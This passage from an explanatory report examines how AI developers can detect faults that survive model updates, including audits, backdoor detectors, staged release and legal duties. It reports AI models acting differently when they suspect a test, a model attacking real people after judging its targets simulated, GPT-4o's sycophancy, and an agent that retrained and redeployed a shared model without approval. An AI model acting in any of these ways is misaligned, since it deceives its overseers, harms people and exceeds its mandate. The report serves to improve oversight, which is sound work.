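| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the suspected fault | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The auditor did best when it could form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the model. But the headline detection rate depends heavily on allowing one false alarm. The harmless models received only 100 audits with each set of tools, so a single false alarm gives a 1% rate. When none were allowed, detection with all the tools fell to 6.2%. Running ten audits and giving the reports to an eleventh auditor was more stable. When the auditors could only inspect the data and question both models, this method detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes without any false alarms, whereas a single auditor with the same tools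 detected 5.6%. Some false alarms reflected a real change, because harmless training had slightly weakened the model's safeguards.

A detection rate near one half limits what a clean audit is worth. If $\pi$ is the probability of a fault before the audit, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, then the probability after a clean audit is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{(1-d)\,\pi}{(1-d)\,\pi + (1-a)(1-\pi)}$$

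With $d = 0.562$, $a = 0.01$ and a 10% chance of a fault beforehand, a clean audit roughly halves the estimated chance of a fault, to 4.7%.

Even that is optimistic for inherited faults, because Egler and colleagues assume that the model was harmless before fine-tuning and look only for what the new training introduced. An auditor with those instructions could find the 60-day promise in both versions and correctly report that the update had not caused it. The company should instead ask the auditor to judge the new model against its written policies and treat the old model as equally suspect.

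### Reading the training and replay data

Searching the data before training can stop a fault from being introduced or reinforced. The replay buffer deserves the closest look because it consists of old behaviour. To find faults that a keyword search would miss, Egler and colleagues had language models summarise every part of the dataset and then summarise the summaries. This revealed harmful examples that made up only 1% of a dataset. The auditor usually missed these examples when it read a few at a time.

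Ready-made safety filters are a poor substitute for testing the updated model. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them on the data they had used to plant backdoors in agents. When the team had altered the data directly, no filter caught more than 7.8% of the bad examples. The filter that caught 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the harmless customer-service examples, because they contained addresses and card numbers. Each altered example looked like normal work, so a filter that checks examples one at a time has little evidence of the backdoor.

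Reading the fine-tuning data cannot reveal a fault already in the weights. It also works poorly against subliminal learning. Egler and colleagues' auditor had more trouble with number sequences written by a misaligned model than with any of the other seven harmful datasets.

### Internal probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values. It can detect something the network still represents but no longer expresses, as Kim and colleagues' classifiers did with old skills. But what it detects isn't necessarily a fault. The appliance company's model still needs the 60-day limit for older purchases, so finding that number with a probe can't show whether the model will misuse it. Probes can also fail. The one that Hossain and colleagues trained to find outdated facts did little better than chance.

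Tools that examine a model's internal values gave the *AuditBench* agent only modest help. On the easiest group of models, its success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with five such tools. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the average with these tools was almost four points lower than with chat alone. The tools sometimes helped much more with a particular fault. One model criticised AI regulation whenever a specific law came up, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates internal values into recognisable features, the agent saw activity related to AI policy and found the fault in 8 runs. It found the fault in 15 runs with prepared openings for the model's answers, which need no access to internal values.

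Evidence from inside a model is also useful only if it leads the auditor to ask the right questions. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features for the format of competition problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating.

### Hidden triggers

All the checks that rely on prompts have trouble detecting backdoors. Without the trigger, a backdoored model gives the same results as a sound one, so passing ordinary tests is no evidence that the backdoor is absent. In one example from Egler and colleagues, a model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests in a standard test and to 57% when the trigger came before each request. Running more ordinary prompts hardly helps, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. The shortest trigger in Cui and colleagues' experiments was three tokens long, and a vocabulary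 of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ sequences of that length.

Some detectors check the network's response to each input for signs of a trigger. Cui and colleagues tested one that uses internal values on their backdoored model with 1.5 billion weights. It flagged 99% of the inputs that contained the trigger, but also 10% of the clean ones. If one customer message in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would correctly flag 99 messages in a million and wrongly flag about 100,000, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. The detector also can't detect anything unless the trigger is in the input, so before a release it is more useful for scanning old conversations and replay data than for checking a fresh set of test questions.

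Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that finds the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights, then flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every triggered case but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. For customer service, the team had set the baseline for normal activation mostly from other kinds of tool use, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. A developer would need clean examples that closely match real use, and would probably have to collect them again when that use changed.

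### A short round of harmless training

For the last check, the developer trains a copy of the new model a little further on harmless data, repeats the tests for known faults and then deletes the copy. The aim is to find faults that the update suppressed but did not erase. The relearning studies suggest this should work, but nobody appears to have measured how reliable it is as a release test.

Suppose the company has trained its model to stop promising 60-day refunds, and the model now passes all 60 questions that the old one failed. The company then trains a copy on questions about warranties and delivery times, with nothing about refunds, and the copy fails 21 of the 60. To interpret this result, the company needs to give the same training to a control model that never had the fault. If the control fails one question, the promise was probably still in the updated model before the extra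 training. If it fails 20, the new data is probably creating the fault. The control matters even more when testing for compliance with harmful requests, because harmless fine-tuning can increase it by itself.

Yoon and colleagues' results suggest using training data with questions in the same sentence forms as the ones that used to fail, even if they concern other subjects. The company should test several checkpoints during the run, since a forgotten answer can return and fade again before it ends. If the fault does not return, that result applies only to the data and amount of training used, and a later update could still revive the fault.

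### When the model suspects a test

These tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it does with customers, and current models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on its trials of models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs in one trial a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

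The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose a model hides a fault whenever it suspects a test, which happens in a share $s$ of trials. After $n$ trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate in real use is then about

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n(1-s)}$$

For 1,000 trials, this is 0.3% if the model never suspects a test and 7.5% if it suspects one 96% of the time. Real tests are probably not that bad, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without changing its answer.

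Awareness can also shift results in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

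It is still unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts an ordinary audit. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that this awareness had shaped one of the model's choices. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how those choices changed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI have also disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than the earlier Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. A clean audit result is consistent with both explanations.

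A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes nothing in the test is real.

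Whether an inherited fault shows up in a test probably depends on whether the model can recognise the behaviour as unwanted. A model that wrongly treats 60 days as the current policy should give the same answer in a test as it gives customers, but it may well recognise a standard set of questions about stereotypes and answer those differently. The company can check the old model for this gap by comparing its test results with its recorded customer conversations. If the old model gave curter replies to customers with imperfect English in 5% of real conversations but never in the test, then a clean test result for the new model is very weak evidence that the fault is gone.

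## Deciding whether to release an update

Test results for an update are usually mixed. Scores may improve while some old faults remain and a tester dislikes something that is hard to name, and someone has to decide whether to release it. OpenAI got this decision wrong in April 2025 and later explained how.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to the company's later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,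 which took about 24 hours.

The GPT-4o update had passed its tests. Scores on maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

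The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The live user test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on both the reward and the test.

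OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If this early assessment is right, part of the sycophancy was an older tendency that the update stopped suppressing, and the rollback suppressed it again without removing it.

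The company promised to let problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, block a release even when the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, offer users an optional early trial, give hands-on testing more weight, and list known limitations with each update. The first promise matters most because it commits the company in advance to a way of handling disagreements between scores and testers.

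### Limits set before training

A developer can make the release decision easier by keeping a register of known faults that lists each fault's rate in the current release, the limit for the next one, and an owner with the authority to stop the release. The developer should set the limits before training, when there is not yet a finished model that people want to release.

The appliance company's register might include these entries:

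| Problem | Owner | Limit | If the new version exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses an order without proof of identity | Data protection officer | No cases in 1,500 conversations | No release |
| Wrongly promises a 60-day refund | Head of returns | 12 failures in 1,000 questions | Fix it, or release under a temporary exception |
| Makes that promise on questions the old model passed | Head of returns | 5 in the same 1,000 | No release until someone has read each case |
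| Anything a tester finds wrong but cannot explain | Release manager | None left uninvestigated | Targeted tests first |

The refund limit allows for statistical error. The company wants a true failure rate below 2%, and 12 failures in 1,000 are compatible with a rate of up to about 1.9%. With 13 failures, that upper bound would exceed 2%.

New and retained faults need separate limits because blocking an update protects users from the faults it would introduce but leaves them with those already in the current version. For example, an update that cuts wrong refund promises from 6% to 4% would fail a limit set below 4%, even though customers would be better off with the update.

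A strict rule against releasing updates with retained faults can do harm, but a lax rule lets those faults stay indefinitely. A temporary exception is a reasonable compromise if it has an expiry date, a named owner and a plan for the fix. If the fault is dangerous, the company should also restrict or withdraw the version already in use, because blocking the update does not protect current users.

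The limit for a retained fault should be a fixed number, not "no worse than the last release". Zhang and colleagues describe how accepted versions become the reference for later comparisons, so a fault in an accepted version stops showing up as a change. Only five of the 14 training frameworks in their survey include a mechanism for deciding which versions to accept.

### From test results to a decision

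The company's coffee-machine update has to improve the score on coffee-machine questions by at least 35 points. The team trains four candidates, and each new one responds to the failures of the one before:

| | Limit | Full replay | Light replay | Light replay, corrected refund answers | The same, with identity examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on coffee-machine questions | At least 35 | 38 | 41 | 40 | 39 |
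| Refund failures in 1,000 | 12 | 52 | 41 | 12 | 11 |
| Of these, on questions the old model passed | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Identity checks skipped in 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first two candidates fail because of the retained fault. Both still do better than the current model, which fails on 60 refund questions. The head of returns could therefore grant an exception, but refuses because corrected training data would take only a week to write.

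The third candidate meets the refund limits but skips the identity check in two of 1,500 test cases. An average over all the tests would hide these failures, but they block the release under the register, and nobody can grant an exception. The team adds conversations with proper identity checks to the training data, and the fourth candidate meets every limit.

That pass is less convincing than a pass on the first attempt would have been. The team has tried four models on the same questions, which raises the chance that one passes by luck, and it wrote the corrected answers after reading the earlier failures. So the company tests the fourth model once on 1,000 reserved questions. The model fails on 10, which is within the limit.

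The tests found no skipped identity checks, but the true rate could still be about one in 500. The company therefore changes its order system to withhold order details until the customer has proved their identity, whatever the model does. It then approves the update for 1% of conversations.

### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release limits the number of people who meet a fault that the tests missed, but each stage has to include enough conversations to reveal one. If the company handles 20,000 conversations a day, a 1% stage covers 200. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000, which takes 15 days at 1% of traffic and a day and a half at 10%. A stage should therefore end after a set number of conversations rather than days.

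Someone also has to recognise the fault when it appears. OpenAI's live comparison of GPT-4o was a small staged release, but it missed the fault because it measured whether users were pleased. The appliance company should score a sample of conversations from both versions against its register, and have people read some conversations that automatic checks haven't flagged.

A developer can also release some capabilities more gradually than others. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first.

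Monitoring also needs a rule for when to pause the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's internal rule for training and testing its strongest models. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. A shop's chatbot needs a less elaborate system, but it still needs a named person who can stop it without calling a meeting.

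### The cost of rolling back

The usual response to a bad update is to roll back to the previous version. This works well when that version is sound, but it also brings back any fault that the update fixed.

Suppose the appliance company answers 2,000 refund questions a day and its test results hold in real use. The new version makes about 22 wrong refund promises a day, down from 120 with the old one. A week after release, monitoring shows that the new version also gives 15 customers a day the wrong instructions for descaling a coffee machine. Rolling back would prevent those 15 errors but add 98 wrong refund promises a day. The company should roll back if the descaling advice could injure someone, but probably not if it only leaves limescale in the machine.

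A full rollback is usually not the best option. The company could send coffee-machine questions to human staff and keep the new version for everything else. It could also restore the old version with a system prompt that states the 30-day limit, much as OpenAI first repaired GPT-4o with a prompt. The company needs to test that prompt before the release, because nobody will have time during an incident. It should also check the rollback version, with its temporary repairs in place, against the same register as the update.

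Restoring the old weights also does not remove the text that the faulty version wrote. If those conversations enter a replay buffer or the next round's training data, the fault can return, as OpenAI's goblins did. The company has to label each stored conversation with the version that produced it, so that it can exclude the faulty version's conversations.

### Matching the checks to the update

Running every check on every update would be too slow. What an update could change is a better guide to its risk than the amount of training. Developers are tempted to let small updates through untested, but ten examples were enough to undo the safety training of Zheng and colleagues' chat model.

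| Update | Checks before release |
|---|---|
| Small adapter on one topic | Known faults, harmful requests, paired answers from both versions |
| Supervised fine-tuning of all the weights | Also bias and old facts, a reading of the new and replayed data, and an unprotected control for the worst retained fault |
| New round of RL | Also long conversations, tool use, automated auditors, and a review of what the reward favours |
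| New base model, or training on another model's answers | All of these, with every fault in the register treated as unresolved |

An adapter is the easiest update to reverse, so the company can accept more uncertainty about it. An RL update needs more caution because behaviour can change suddenly late in training, as it did in one of Lai and colleagues' backdoored models. The final tests therefore have to use the exact weights that will go to users.

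Composer's five-hour update cycle leaves time only for automatic tests, so a developer working at that speed could add a full audit each week that compares the model with a fixed older version as well as the latest one. The developer should roll back only to audited versions, and a limit on total change since the last audit would catch slow drift.

### Updates outside the release process

All of this assumes that someone decides to update the model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a case in which nobody made that decision. Irregular set up two copies of one openly available model. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. The application scored 0% on the test queries.

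Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the fine-tuned version, both for the application and for future copies of the agent.

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably. Irregular also showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later, and could stop refusing a request it had learned to refuse. The change affected every service that used the shared model.

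The experiment gave the agent everything it needed, including the means to deploy a new model, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary companies, but it shows that a release process can fail without anyone breaking a rule. The agent had permission to train and to deploy, and nobody had decided whether it could train a model and then deploy it. Testing only the query language would have made the repair look successful.

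Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on who evaluates and approves the result. In practice, the serving system can accept only weights whose digital fingerprint matches an approved version. A log of training jobs would be less reliable because it could miss some changes. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights edited itself without a training run.

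### When AI companies reassess an updated model

The large developers' published frameworks focus on dangerous capabilities, so an update can bring back or preserve a bias without triggering a new assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The thresholds concern harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework also covers incremental updates whose capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. A model fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures.

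In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements, while the older framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its safety report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting those risks no longer hold, for example because further post-training has materially changed a model's capabilities. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Releasing an updated model may trigger lighter tests. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

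OpenAI's public safety reports mostly describe new versions by comparing them with old ones. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for its predecessors. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responds more safely to difficult requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This comparison is useful, but it leaves out any fault that the two models share equally. After release, OpenAI (2026) also revised some of Astra's alignment tests and added the new results to the model's system card. A developer that changes a test has to rerun the older model on it too, to tell which faults persist.

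Anthropic and Google at first used fixed intervals for reassessing models. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic reassessed a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google's first framework, from the same year, aimed for a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since rewritten these policies. Counting accumulated fine-tuning was a good idea because it covers a series of updates that are each too small to trigger a review.

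### What the law requires after a modification

None of the main rules on modified AI specifically requires a developer to show which known faults survived an update. Most focus on whether a change has created new risks, although some general duties also cover existing ones.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial. An update would not trigger a new assessment merely because it left an old bias in place.

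Other parts of the Act could still apply to that bias. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout a system's life and correct a system that does not comply. If the system keeps learning, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on retained faults. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A shop's customer-service model would not normally be high-risk.

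Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, further training by the original developer is part of the same model's life cycle, so the duties continue through each update. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and very few fine-tuning runs come close. OpenAI's six-monthly check comes from the voluntary code of practice. The code allows exceptions, including one for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but a model could meet that standard with the same faults as its reference.

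California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" one. The largest developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. The law's risk assessments concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, so they don't cover most social biases and outdated facts.

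The US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical devices comes closest to setting limits before training. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan and, once the agency has authorised it, make the listed changes without a new application for each. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for retraining and testing with acceptance criteria, and an assessment of the risks, including unintended bias. That assessment compares the device with and without each change, so a bias present in both versions could go undetected. A manufacturer can prevent this by setting acceptance criteria that include an absolute limit for each known fault.
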